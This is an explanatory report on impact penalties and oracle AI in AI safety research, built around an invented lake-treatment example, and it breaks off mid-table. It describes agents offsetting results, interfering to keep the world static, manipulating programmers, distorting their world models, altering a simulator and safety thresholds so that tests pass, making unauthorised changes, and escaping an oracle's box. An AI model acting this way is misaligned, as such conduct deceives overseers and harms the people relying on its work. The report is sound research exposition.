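# Impact penalties in AI objectives, and asking an oracle AI about the impact of an action

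## Oracles, agents and the idea of impact

In AI safety research, the impact of an action is how much the world differs, in respects that matter, from how it would have been without the action. Researchers took up the idea because a capable AI system that pursues a harmless-sounding goal may also change many other things. One response is to subtract an impact penalty for those changes from the system's reward. People can also use the same comparison with an oracle AI, a system whose only intended way of affecting the world is to answer questions. Before taking a large action, they could ask it how much the action would change, which raises the question of whether they could trust the answer.

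### Some terms and an invented lake

This report uses an invented example, with invented numbers, throughout. A lake that supplies a town has an algal bloom, and the water authority plans to treat it with a chemical that kills algae. The bloom might fade without treatment. The chemical may harm fish, but so may the bloom. If residents hear that the treatment is risky, some will switch to bottled water whatever happens in the lake.

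Suppose the lake has a 40% chance of being clear in 30 days if the authority does nothing, and a 90% chance if it applies the standard dose. The chance of a large fish die-off is 10% without treatment and 25% with it. These figures are a small part of two probability distributions over future worlds, one without treatment and one with it. Each distribution assigns a probability to every way the future might go, and the probabilities add up to one. The full distributions would cover the algae, the fish, the tap water and the town together, since these depend on one another.

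An objective is a rule for scoring outcomes, and the system tries to maximize the score. Because the outcome is uncertain, the system compares actions by expected utility, which is the average score weighted by the probability of each outcome. If the objective gives one point for a clear lake and zero otherwise, doing nothing has an expected utility of 0.4 and the standard dose has an expected utility of 0.9.

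Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give working definitions that make no claim about minds. A system "has beliefs" about a complex domain if it can make predictions or answer questions about it, and it "has goals" if it optimises an objective. An agent is a system that pursues goals by producing a series of actions. An oracle must have beliefs under these definitions, but whether it must also have goals was an early point of dispute.

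Much of the formal work on impact models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states *S*, each describing the world at one moment, and a set of actions *A*. A transition rule *T* gives the probabilities of the next state for every state and action, and a reward function *R* scores each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a policy is a rule that picks an action in each state and later rewards usually count somewhat less. For the lake, a state might record algae, oxygen, fish and bottled-water sales, and each day's action would be a dose or nothing. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) write the do-nothing action as ∅. They present such formalisations as illustrations and first steps,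 still some way from being applicable to real problems.

### Harmless goals and drastic means

Suppose the authority now hands the decision to an agent with the one-point objective and adds a third option, a triple dose that has a 92% chance of clearing the lake and a 70% chance of killing most of the fish. The agent picks the triple dose because its expected utility is 0.02 higher than the standard dose's and the objective does not mention the fish. Their death would be a side effect, a change caused by the action that is not part of the task.

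Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrate the same problem with a robot that has to move a box across a room. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, and a vase stands in the most efficient path, it will probably knock the vase over. They argue that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so even a tiny advantage for the task can justify major disruption. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Taylor and colleagues quote, similarly argued that if an objective depends on only *k* of the *n* variables a system can influence, the system will often push the other *n* − *k* to extreme values.

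How drastic a system's plans can be depends on what it is able to do. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) consider three ordinary goals: making paperclips, filtering the spam in an email account, and curing a person's cancer. A weak system would probably pursue them as intended, by improving production, sorting messages and looking for compounds that attack cancer cells. A very powerful one would have more options. It could take over the Earth's resources to make paperclips, then start on the other planets. It could stop the spam by shutting down the whole internet, and get rid of the cancer by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body. The naive paperclip goal not only permits the drastic plan but requires it, because more paperclips always score higher.

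The obvious fix is to add the missing conditions, but the list keeps growing. Armstrong and Levinstein show how it begins with a ban on killing anyone or inadvertently causing deaths, then needs clauses about imprisonment, then about happiness and liberty, because a more powerful system can affect more of the world. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, notes that even for much simpler robots, writing out every safety constraint is laborious and the result is brittle. The Alignment Forum's reference page *Low impact* adds that a list of bad effects is a blacklist, which fails as soon as the system can affect something nobody thought to include.

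Present systems already show the mild form of the problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. In one task, the user asks for a meeting to be moved to 11 o'clock, and the unwanted side effect is sending new invitations to outside partners. The models made a change that the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the models should have asked first and any change counted as a violation. On unambiguous tasks, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%. These figures count breaches of permission, some of which may have done no harm.

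*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looks for damage that agents do in coding tasks. One task asks the agent for a script that appends one file to another without duplicating the text if it is run again. An agent can satisfy this by emptying the source file, which the user never asked it to change. Frontier agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm being tested. An automated search created the tasks by altering ordinary ones until some weaker agent both succeeded and caused harm, and the benchmark keeps 150 of the 1,046 cases it found. The 37% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents do damage in everyday use.

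Both benchmarks work because someone could list the relevant effects. The office test specifies which changes each request permits, and the coding test checks for one named harm per task. Such a list is feasible for an inbox or a folder of files but much harder to write for a lake and a town, because the most important effect may be one that nobody at the authority has considered.

Armstrong and Levinstein therefore propose to limit an AI's effects in general, without first saying which of them are bad. They start by comparing the probabilities of future worlds given that the AI was turned on with the probabilities given that it was not. If the two distributions are close in the respects that matter, impact is low. Naiff and Goel describe a low-impact action as one that makes little difference compared with what would otherwise have happened. Checking this requires a default world to compare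 with, a measure of the difference, and a model that predicts what the action will do.

Researchers disagree about how much this helps. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, thinks that a simple quantity, roughly "impact on everything", might serve as an upper bound on impact on whatever people care about. He has the intuition that aliens with quite different values could work out a measure that humans would also regard as safe. Naiff and Goel are more doubtful. A slight push to the Earth could, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets, which would displace far more mass than killing every human being. They think a measure must draw on human values at least enough to give people more weight than orbits. The lake example supports their view on a smaller scale, because somebody must decide whether to include dead fish and bottled-water sales in the comparison.

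### How oracles and reduced impact entered the debate

The oracle is the older of the two proposals. *Oracle AI*, a page on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this discussion took place, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. By 2008 the suggestion came up often enough for Eliezer Yudkowsky to write a general reply, *Dreams of Friendliness*. It disputes the usual claim that an oracle would need no goals because it would just answer questions. Yudkowsky argued that a system that answers hard questions well is optimising, whether or not anyone calls that a goal, because it has to choose what information to gather, how to reason about it, and which of a vast number of possible answers to give.

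His other argument concerned the rule that an oracle should affect the world only through its answers. No physical machine can obey this rule. A spinning hard drive exerts gravity, which shifts objects outside the room by perhaps the width of a neutron, and chaotic processes such as the weather can amplify such a small shift into a large one. If every available action breaks the rule, it can't be used to choose between them. Yudkowsky concluded that specifying an oracle was a large problem that looked small, not that building one was impossible. The hard-drive argument also explains why later definitions of impact are limited to differences that matter or that someone could predict.

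*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) was the first long academic treatment of the proposal. It defines an oracle as an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, and reviews ways to control one. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, warns that a superintelligent system confined to a text channel could still persuade or trick its keepers, or become so useful that nobody dared to switch it off.

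The companion paper nonetheless argues that a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to have their own values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. This argument is good for questions of fact but weaker for questions about impact. "How much will change?" has no single accurate answer until someone specifies which changes count, and the same groups would disagree about that.

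Work on reduced impact began at about the same time. Stuart Armstrong's *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013) builds on several ideas he had posted a year earlier and mentions Bostrom's name for the same aim, "domesticity". The post describes a deliberately unrealistic experiment. A "master" AI in a sealed box can only write the program for a second, "disciple" AI. After 30 minutes a random process decides, with equal probability, whether the program is copied into the disciple or nothing happens. After an hour an explosion destroys everything in the box. The master gains utility if the disciple builds a paperclip, and is penalized if the future after the explosion looks different depending on whether the program was copied.

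The master can then choose among three kinds of disciple. One that does nothing gets no reward and no penalty. One that builds a paperclip and stops gets nearly the full reward with almost no penalty, since the explosion removes the evidence. One that tries to reorganise the universe also secures the paperclip, but the two futures then differ enormously and the penalty should be huge. The master picks the second, provided that it cannot trace the tiny, chaotic consequences of a single paperclip. If it can trace some of them, Armstrong expects it to fall back on the disciple that does nothing, which is a fairly safe failure.

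One reader objected that people might learn whether the paperclip had existed, and that this knowledge would change the future. The disciple would then have a reason to disable sensors, or to build the paperclip at the last second. Armstrong replied that in this example nobody observes the box, and that getting useful work out of such a system was the next challenge.

### Charging for impact and asking about it

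That challenge differs between the two uses of an impact measure. Inside an agent's objective, the measure lowers the score of plans that change a lot, even if the changes are good. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that has to build a house with low impact. A house normally affects its occupant's life and career and the local economy. All of these effects count as impact, so the system might score best by building the house and keeping the occupant out. Similarly, an agent at the lake could clear the bloom and then stop the town from finding out.

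An agent also searches through plans, and the search will tend to find any plan whose effects the measure misses. Yudkowsky therefore says that an advanced agent should have no way to exert a large influence that its measure would rate as small, even if the agent suddenly had perfect control over every particle in the universe.

The other use leaves the decision with people. The Alignment Forum page suggests that a measure could alert operators to all the large impacts of a plan, sorted by size, even if it were not good enough to serve as a blanket instruction to minimise impact. At the lake, the clearing of the bloom would come near the top of the report, and nobody would object to it. The effect on the fish might come next, and the authority could reconsider the dose. The people reading the report judge which changes are good, so the measure does not have to. It must still distinguish large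 impacts from small ones, because a report that rates every action as high impact, on the grounds that every action affects everything a little, is useless to them.

The two uses are easy to confuse because either can involve an oracle. One application Yudkowsky lists is an oracle that tries not to affect anything outside its box apart from its output. There, the measure is part of the oracle's objective and restrains its own behaviour. An impact query is a formal question about the effects of an action that somebody else is about to take, in this case the water authority.

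Leaving the action to people removes some of the danger. Amodei and colleagues observe that systems that only output recommendations typically have limited potential for harm, whereas systems in direct control can do damage that people cannot necessarily correct. But the speech systems they had in mind are very different from an oracle that a town relies on for its water, and an answer can have effects of its own. Suppose the authority asks the oracle how different the lake and the town will be in 30 days if it treats the water. The authority publishes the reply, which includes a 25% chance of a fish die-off. Some residents stop drinking tap water that evening, before anyone has added the chemical to the lake.

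## Adding an impact penalty to an objective

An agent that treats the lake by itself, with nobody reading a report first, has to weigh side effects inside its objective. Armstrong and Levinstein write that objective as

*U* = *u* − μ*R*

where *u* is the score for the task, *R* is the impact penalty, and the penalty weight μ sets how much the penalty counts. The agent chooses the plan with the highest *U*. People have to define *u* and *R* and choose μ before the agent starts.

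### Why the task score needs a ceiling

If an AI earns one point for every paperclip it makes, without limit, enough extra paperclips will outweigh the penalty for seizing a continent's steel, however large that penalty is. Armstrong (2012), in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, therefore imagines a paperclip maker whose score stops rising at a thousand paperclips.

If *u* runs from 0 to 1, an agent that scores 0.2 by doing nothing can gain at most 0.8 by acting, so it will reject any plan for which μ*R* is more than 0.8. Armstrong and Levinstein add that a score close to the maximum should be fairly easy to reach. They also want *R* to have no upper limit, so that more impact always brings a larger penalty. But their first measure of impact is a difference between two probabilities, so it can't exceed 1. With that measure, the limit on *u* can rule out the worst plans in this example only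 if μ is above 0.8.

### The world to compare with

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which the AI fails to switch on. To make that world possible, they would send the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. *X* is the event that the signal arrives, and ¬*X* is the event that it does not. They would also seal the AI in a box, so that outsiders can't tell whether it is running and only its decisions make a difference. One weakness, which they acknowledge, is that engineers who saw the AI fail to start would probably try again. The baseline world would then contain the same AI, started slightly later.

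Later work on learning agents uses baselines that a simulator can compute. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested three of them in small grid worlds.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, which in the lake example is the lake as it is today. The agent is then penalized for every later change, including fish hatching in spring, so it has a reason to prevent such changes. Researchers call this interference. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. Under two of the three deviation measures, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because once the person ate it, the starting state could not be restored.

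A baseline of inaction from the start avoids this. It is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted, so the fish hatch in both worlds and add no penalty. But the result that people wanted is also a lasting difference from this baseline, so the agent can reduce its penalty by undoing it. In another test, the agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a belt that would have carried it over the edge. It then put the vase back on the belt, and the vase broke as it would have anyway. Five of the eight penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tried led to this offsetting, and a sixth did so some of the time. The other two did not penalize reversible changes, so there was nothing to offset. An agent rewarded for clear water on day 30 would have a reason to bring the algae back on day 31.

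The remaining baseline, inaction from now on, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the agent has already done. The agent is penalized once for a change, when it makes it, and undoing the change doesn't reduce the penalty. No penalty led to offsetting with this baseline. To catch delayed effects, however, the comparison has to project what follows from both options on the assumption that the agent does nothing more, which can be a bad assumption. If an agent driving on a winding road stops steering, the car will crash at the next bend. The baseline therefore always includes a crash, and the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee over the seats. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, regard finding a safe default for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem. Running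 a waterworks is such a task, since stopping the pumps is not a neutral action.

Keeping the penalty in place even if the agent undoes the effect also causes a problem. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping, letting in wind that will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door. The robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes it, so the penalty gives it no reason to do so. People want the agent to undo the side effects of its methods but leave the result alone. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph to identify which effects follow from reaching the goal, and forbidding the agent to undo those effects but no others. This requires a task with a clear end point and a correct graph. Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans for a limited period and compares the whole plan with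 inaction over that period. The robot would then close the door, but would have no reason to reverse old changes that people have since come to rely on.

### The largest change in probability

The exact positions of particles will differ between the two worlds as soon as the AI starts. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore use coarse-graining, which treats two worlds as the same if they agree on a chosen list of variables. Each combination of values forms a cell. Their first measure is

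*R* = max over *w* of |*P*(*V*(*w*) | *X*) − *P*(*V*(*w*) | ¬*X*)|

where *V*(*w*) is the list of values in world *w*. The AI estimates the probability of each cell with itself on and with itself off, and *R* is the largest difference. Their sample variables include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They want millions or billions of these, so that the AI can't gain great power without disturbing some. Nobody has to measure them, because the AI works from its own estimates. An AI that already controlled the world could hold every variable at its expected value, so the penalty has to stop it before that point.

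In the lake example, suppose the list has only two variables: tap water and bottled-water sales on day 30. The table adds a drastic plan to drain the lake.

| Outcome on day 30 | Untreated | Treated | Drained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap water safe, normal sales | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Tap water unsafe, normal sales | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Tap water safe, high sales | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Tap water unsafe, high sales | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.65 |

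Treatment has an *R* of 0.10 and draining has an *R* of 0.60. Treatment's 0.10 comes entirely from improvements, because it makes safe water with normal sales more likely and makes unsafe water that people don't replace with bottled water less likely. A plan that lowered the probability of the first outcome to 0.60 and raised the probability of the second to 0.25 would receive the same penalty. The extra risk to the fish adds nothing to the penalty because fish are not on the list.

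Lindner and colleagues show how an impact penalty can backfire, using the example of a chemical plant penalised according to the mass of its waste. The plant's controller would choose a reaction that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of oxygen. Changing the penalty weight doesn't solve this, because a high weight shuts the plant and a lower one still leads the controller to choose the toxic reaction.

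Taking the largest difference can also make *R* shrink when the list grows. Suppose the authority adds ten unrelated facts, each as unpredictable as a coin toss. Every cell splits into 1,024 smaller ones, and *R* for treatment falls from 0.10 to about 0.0001, although the plan is the same. Adding up all the differences, as one formula in Armstrong's 2012 post does, gives 0.24 with or without the ten extra facts.

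The usual way to compare two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up *P* log(*P*/*Q*) over all outcomes. It becomes infinite if *P* gives any probability to an outcome that *Q* rules out. This always happens if the outcomes include whether the AI is on, because "the AI is off" has probability 1 given ¬*X* and probability 0 given *X*, so the sum contains the logarithm of 1/0. Armstrong and Levinstein mention bounded alternatives but leave open whether they would work. For the four cells in the table, the divergence from untreated to treated is finite, about 0.08 bits, because every outcome is possible either way. It would become infinite if we added a variable for traces of the chemical and the untreated lake could not contain any.

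### Importance and detectability

Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures starts from the idea that a powerful, unrestrained AI would be the most important fact about the future. If the AI has low impact, learning that it was on should barely change how well anybody expects things to go:

*R* = max over *u*′ and *S* of |*E*(*u*′ | *S*, *X*) − *E*(*u*′ | *S*, ¬*X*)|

Here *u*′ ranges over a large set of utility functions, *S* ranges over sets of other facts, and *E* is the expected value. The facts matter because a plan might help in wet months and do equal harm in dry ones. The average would then show no effect, but the comparison for a dry month would show the harm.

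At the lake, an angler who cares only about avoiding a fish die-off has an expected utility of 0.90 without treatment and 0.75 with it, a loss of 0.15. A resident who cares only about safe tap water gains 0.12, and a swimmer who wants a clear lake gains 0.50. *R* is the largest of these changes, 0.50. The measure includes the harm to the fish, but the swimmer's gain, which is the purpose of the treatment, determines the penalty. Someone also has to choose the utility functions. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that an AI could choose a class of functions broad enough to include whatever people may care about.

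They also consider undetectability. If no trace remains of someone who may have lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had little impact. The corresponding penalty is

*R* = *E*′(|*P*(*g* | *X*, *b*) − *P*(*g* | ¬*X*, *b*)|)

where *b* is background information and *g* is an event at some later time, perhaps 50 years on. *P* is what an ideal reasoner would conclude, and *E*′ is the AI's own, more limited estimate of that. An ideal reasoner with all the evidence might always detect the AI, so they propose revealing the evidence gradually. They look for the smallest share of it, ρ, at which one hypothesis becomes about ten times as likely as the other. If the lake's sediment gives the treatment away after 1% of the evidence, the impact was large. In their formula *R* equals this ρ, which gets smaller as impact grows, so a working penalty would have to reverse it, for example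 by using 1 − ρ.

They also suggest comparing only the shapes of the two distributions, such as their averages and peaks. In the lake example, this could miss a harmful change. If a plan reversed the untreated column to 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.70, the column would contain the same four numbers, but unsafe water with high sales would become the most likely outcome.

All these measures rely on the AI's own estimates. Naiff and Goel point out that this gives the AI a reason to alter its world model until its plans appear harmless.

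### Choosing the penalty weight

Suppose *u* is the expected share of the next 30 days on which the lake is free of algae. Doing nothing scores 0.2, treatment scores 0.9, and draining scores 1.0 because an empty lake has no algae. Using *R* from the table,

- *U*(nothing) = 0.2
- *U*(treatment) = 0.9 − 0.10μ
- *U*(draining) = 1.0 − 0.60μ

The agent chooses treatment, as the authority wants, if μ is between 0.2 and 7. Below 0.2 it drains the lake, and above 7 it leaves the bloom alone.

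The authority would not know these limits in advance, so the natural method is to start with a very large μ, at which the agent does nothing, and reduce it until the agent acts. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million steps might produce no action and the next might go past the safe range. This could happen in the lake example if the chosen variables missed most of the damage from draining, so that its *R* was 0.11 instead of 0.60. As μ fell, draining would overtake doing nothing at about 7.3, before treatment did at 7. The agent's first action would be to drain the lake, and no value of μ would make it pick treatment.

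Published experiments avoid this danger because failure in them does little harm. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best on a separate measure of what the designers really wanted. Nobody has such a measure for a town or can drain a lake several times to find the right weight.

Lindner and colleagues note that a weight can also correspond to a limit on impact. The authority could ask for the plan with the highest *u* among those with *R* below a fixed cap, and any cap between 0.10 and 0.60 would select treatment. A cap may be easier to discuss than an exchange rate between algae and probabilities, but it depends just as much on *R* being accurate.

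### Pink cars and cured cancers

Yudkowsky's objections concern a far more capable agent that has to cure cancer or paint every car pink while changing as little else as possible.

If impact means the number of things an action affects, then every action affects everything, as with the spinning hard drive. All plans get the same maximum penalty, so the penalty no longer influences the choice. Yudkowsky worries that an agent with a crude model of the world could pass its safety tests, then learn more physics and no longer be restrained by the penalty. A harmless version of this problem occurred in the sushi test, where one deviation measure depended only on how easily the agent could return to the starting state. Returning was impossible whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and the agent behaved as if there were none.

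Measuring the size of changes causes a similar problem in chaotic systems such as the weather. If opening a tin of paint will eventually rearrange the whole atmosphere, then deliberately causing a hurricane adds little to the total change. A penalty can also become too large. One proposed penalty was a fraction whose denominator could come close to zero. An agent with that penalty would neglect its task and spend all its effort making enormous but very improbable penalties even less probable.

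Other failures occur when an agent tries too hard to match the baseline. If it tracks the world's death rate, it might cure cancer and then kill enough people to bring the rate back up, which is another case of offsetting. Yudkowsky also describes stasis incentives, which are reasons to keep the rest of the world on its original course. The agent might edit its programmers' minds so that they behave as though it had done nothing, or even spread across the galaxies to keep everything there as it would have been.

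Exempting every consequence of completing the task from the penalty would allow acceptable ones, such as owners noticing that their cars are pink or cured patients living longer, but also unacceptable ones, such as the spread of paint made of self-replicating machines. A narrower exemption would cover only the consequences that most ways of doing the task share. Owners would notice almost any pink paint, but very little pink paint replicates itself. Yudkowsky's counterexample to this narrower exemption is an order to shut down a nuclear power plant, where nobody wants the agent to aim for the typical release of radioactivity. The agent seems to need human values to tell acceptable consequences from unacceptable ones, and the low-impact approach was meant to avoid that need.

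### Foreseeable effects

To handle chaos, Armstrong proposes that the agent first estimate the probability of each cell with and without its action, and only then subtract. If a town has a 2% chance of a hurricane this year whether or not the agent opens the paint, the difference is zero, even though the actual storms would differ. If the agent deliberately caused a hurricane, the probability would rise to nearly 100%, and the penalty would be correspondingly large. Lindner and colleagues recommend the same approach, but in 2021 they knew of no concrete method that used it.

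Yudkowsky doubts that ignorance should excuse an agent. The agent might release a poison on the grounds that it can't predict who will die. Coarse-graining can deal with this case only if the variables include the number of deaths, which the agent can predict without knowing who will die.

In the discussion below Armstrong's 2012 post, Yudkowsky predicted that a powerful agent would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its butterfly effects. One reply was that *u* has a ceiling, so if acting can gain the agent at most 1, it will never accept a penalty above 1 when it could do nothing instead. This argument is sound if doing nothing incurs almost no penalty, but if merely running the AI already incurs a large one, the agent still has a reason to reduce it by drastic means.

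Some large effects are not chaotic. Another commenter imagined an oracle that has to say whether a certain computer program will ever stop. The oracle can foresee that a "yes" will complete a proof, which will lead to new physics and then to a new source of energy. Refusing to answer would also have effects, because it would show people that the answer was important.

### Letting the wanted effect through

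Armstrong and Levinstein's way around this is to leave the AI's message out of the penalty. Let *O* be the message. A separate device sends a random message if the AI is off, so that every *O* is at least possible without it. The penalty then compares only worlds with the same message:

*R* = max over *w* of |*P*(*V*(*w*) | *X*, *O*) − *P*(*V*(*w*) | ¬*X*, *O*)|

The message's consequences now happen in both worlds, so the AI isn't penalized for them. It is penalized heavily if it also escapes from its box, because the escape happens in only one world. The method blocks other routes of influence, but Armstrong and Levinstein stress that it does not make the message safe.

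To restrain the message too, they replace *O* with an announcement of success, *A*. In their example, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, a device picks one at random. *A* is the later announcement that the chosen stock beat all the others, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000 without the AI. The AI's advice must lead to a world much like the one in which people picked the best stock by luck. At the lake, the AI could recommend one of 20 treatment schedules, and *A* could be an announcement on day 30 that the water is clear and the fish are alive. The AI makes a good outcome more likely, but only one that could plausibly have happened anyway. If success without the AI were extremely unlikely, the comparison world might be strange, so the method suits modest tasks best.

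In a thought experiment about a larger task, two AIs, Alice and Bob, have to aim a laser at an asteroid on course for Earth. Alice supplies the horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one. Alice's penalty measures her impact only in worlds where Bob was never turned on. In those worlds the laser misses even if her coordinate is correct, so giving the correct one has little impact. Bob's penalty likewise covers only worlds where Alice was never turned on, so both can give correct coordinates and the laser hits the asteroid.

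The scheme fails if Alice and Bob can move around and notice each other, because each must then act on an assumption it can see is false. Armstrong had already described another gap in *High impact from low impact* (2015), in which one AI builds a helper that behaves well if the other AI is off and dangerously if the other AI is on. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Armstrong's post *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), questioned whether the laser needs such a scheme. If people have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, a safe oracle for mathematics can do the calculation. If the AI has to work out the physics itself, even a "correct" coordinate might exploit an effect nobody intended.

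### How much a safe objective has to specify

A penalty would matter less if people could write a task score that was safe by itself. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a result about how hard that is for objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. Designers can fix any one such failure after finding it, but they can't list them all beforehand.

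In the formal model, *r*\* is the designer's true reward and *r̂* is the imperfect version maximised by an agent that knows its environment well. Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe with two reference values. *V*₀ is the best expected result of acting with no knowledge of the environment or of the designer's wishes. For instance, a robot with random controls falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. *V̄* is the best expected result when a capable agent maximises a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. It is much lower than *V*₀ because the agent rearranges the world without regard for the designer's wishes. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *V*† between the two.

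To stay above the threshold, *r̂* must contain a minimum amount of information about *r*\*:

*I*(*r*\*; *r̂*) ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*(*V*† ‖ *V̄* + σ̄/2)

The left side is the number of bits that *r̂* carries about *r*\*. On the right, *p* is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no events with the given probabilities, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the unrelated one. Roughly, *D* reflects how much information it takes to identify a safe outcome. Since most outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, the designer needs a list of about 1/*p* safe ones.

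Whether this amount is prohibitive depends on the numbers. If *V*† is 0.5, *V̄* + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and *p* is one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is easy to supply. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suppose that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. Their conclusion requires safe outcomes to be extremely rare and hard to describe.

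The proof also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so you learn nothing about an outcome from finding out that an almost identical one is terrible. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups with equal rewards. Marklund and colleagues argue that the list stays as long, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. This argument is less convincing for broad groups, because if a capable agent can almost always reach some world in a group, 1/*p* is close to 1 and the minimum shrinks to about *D*.

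An impact penalty is meant to use such a group, the worlds that resemble the baseline. The theorem also doesn't cover impact penalties. It covers rewards that depend only on the outcome and that designers fix without knowing the environment, but the penalty *R* depends on what would have happened in that environment without the agent.

A third theorem concerns agents with limited power to optimise. Marklund and colleagues subtract a penalty for departing from the best uninformed behaviour, and a number λ sets how strongly the agent pursues its reward relative to that penalty. Under a mild condition, some reward and some value of λ give a better result than *V*₀, however few bits the designer can supply. The theorem gives no way to find this λ, the same difficulty Armstrong and Levinstein had with μ.

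## Measuring impact by what remains achievable

A penalty based on a list of variables misses whatever nobody put on the list, such as the fish in the lake. Another approach bases the penalty on what the agent could still achieve after the action. If the chemical kills the fish, an agent later asked to supply the town's fish market would fail. The loss therefore adds to the penalty even if the designers never thought about fish, although the agent's model of the world still has to include them.

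### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability, one of the measures in their sushi and vase tests. The calculation begins with how easily the agent could get from its present state *s* to another state *x*:

*V*ₓ(*s*) = max over policies of *E*(γ^*N*)

*N* is the number of steps the agent needs, and γ is a discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes distant states count for less. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach again has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, the formula gives the probability of ever getting there. The penalty then compares the state after the action with the baseline state *s*′:

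*d*(*s*, *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) × Σₓ max(*V*ₓ(*s*′) − *V*ₓ(*s*), 0)

This is the average loss of reachability over all |*S*| states. A state that becomes easier to reach adds nothing.

Suppose three yes-or-no facts describe the lake completely: whether it contains algae, fish and traces of the chemical. Suppose also that the agent could reach all eight possible states from the untreated lake. Killing the fish permanently puts four of those states out of reach, so with γ at 1 the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. If the chemical also never washes out, only two states remain reachable and the penalty is 0.75. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, would be 1 in both cases.

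In one test, the agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer route pushes it sideways, where the agent can still move it. Neither push is strictly reversible, because the agent ends up on the far side of the box. The simpler penalty was therefore at its maximum either way, and the agent took the short route with every baseline. With relative reachability, it took the longer route, because a box in a corner makes more states unreachable.

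The exact calculation covers every pair of states, so for a world with a billion states, it would require a billion billion comparisons. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a sample of representative states instead. They also suggest giving more weight to the states people care about, which designers could learn from human feedback.

### Attainable utility preservation

Alexander Turner's 2018 essay *Towards a New Impact Measure* generalized the idea from states to goals, defining impact as change in the ability to achieve goals. An action can use up resources that other goals need, or it can provide resources and abilities that help with almost any goal. Making one paperclip does little of either, while turning the planet into paperclips leaves almost nothing for other goals. Turner considered measuring humanity's ability to achieve its goals, but used the agent's own ability as a stand-in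 because it is simpler and, he argued, leads to better behaviour.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed this into attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer chooses some auxiliary goals, which are reward functions that the agent never actually pursues. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect for goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then devoted itself to that goal. The penalty compares this with doing nothing (∅):

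Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

The agent then maximizes

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

where *R* is the reward for the task and λ is the penalty weight. Scale(*s*) is the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), and dividing by it prevents the units of the auxiliary goals from affecting the result.

In the lake example, suppose one auxiliary goal is to have many fish and the other is to store a lot of water. Action A is the standard dose. Action B drains the lake into a reservoir, which removes the bloom faster but kills most of the fish.

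| Action | Fish goal | Storage goal | Penalty | Scaled penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A: standard dose | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1/15 | 1 |
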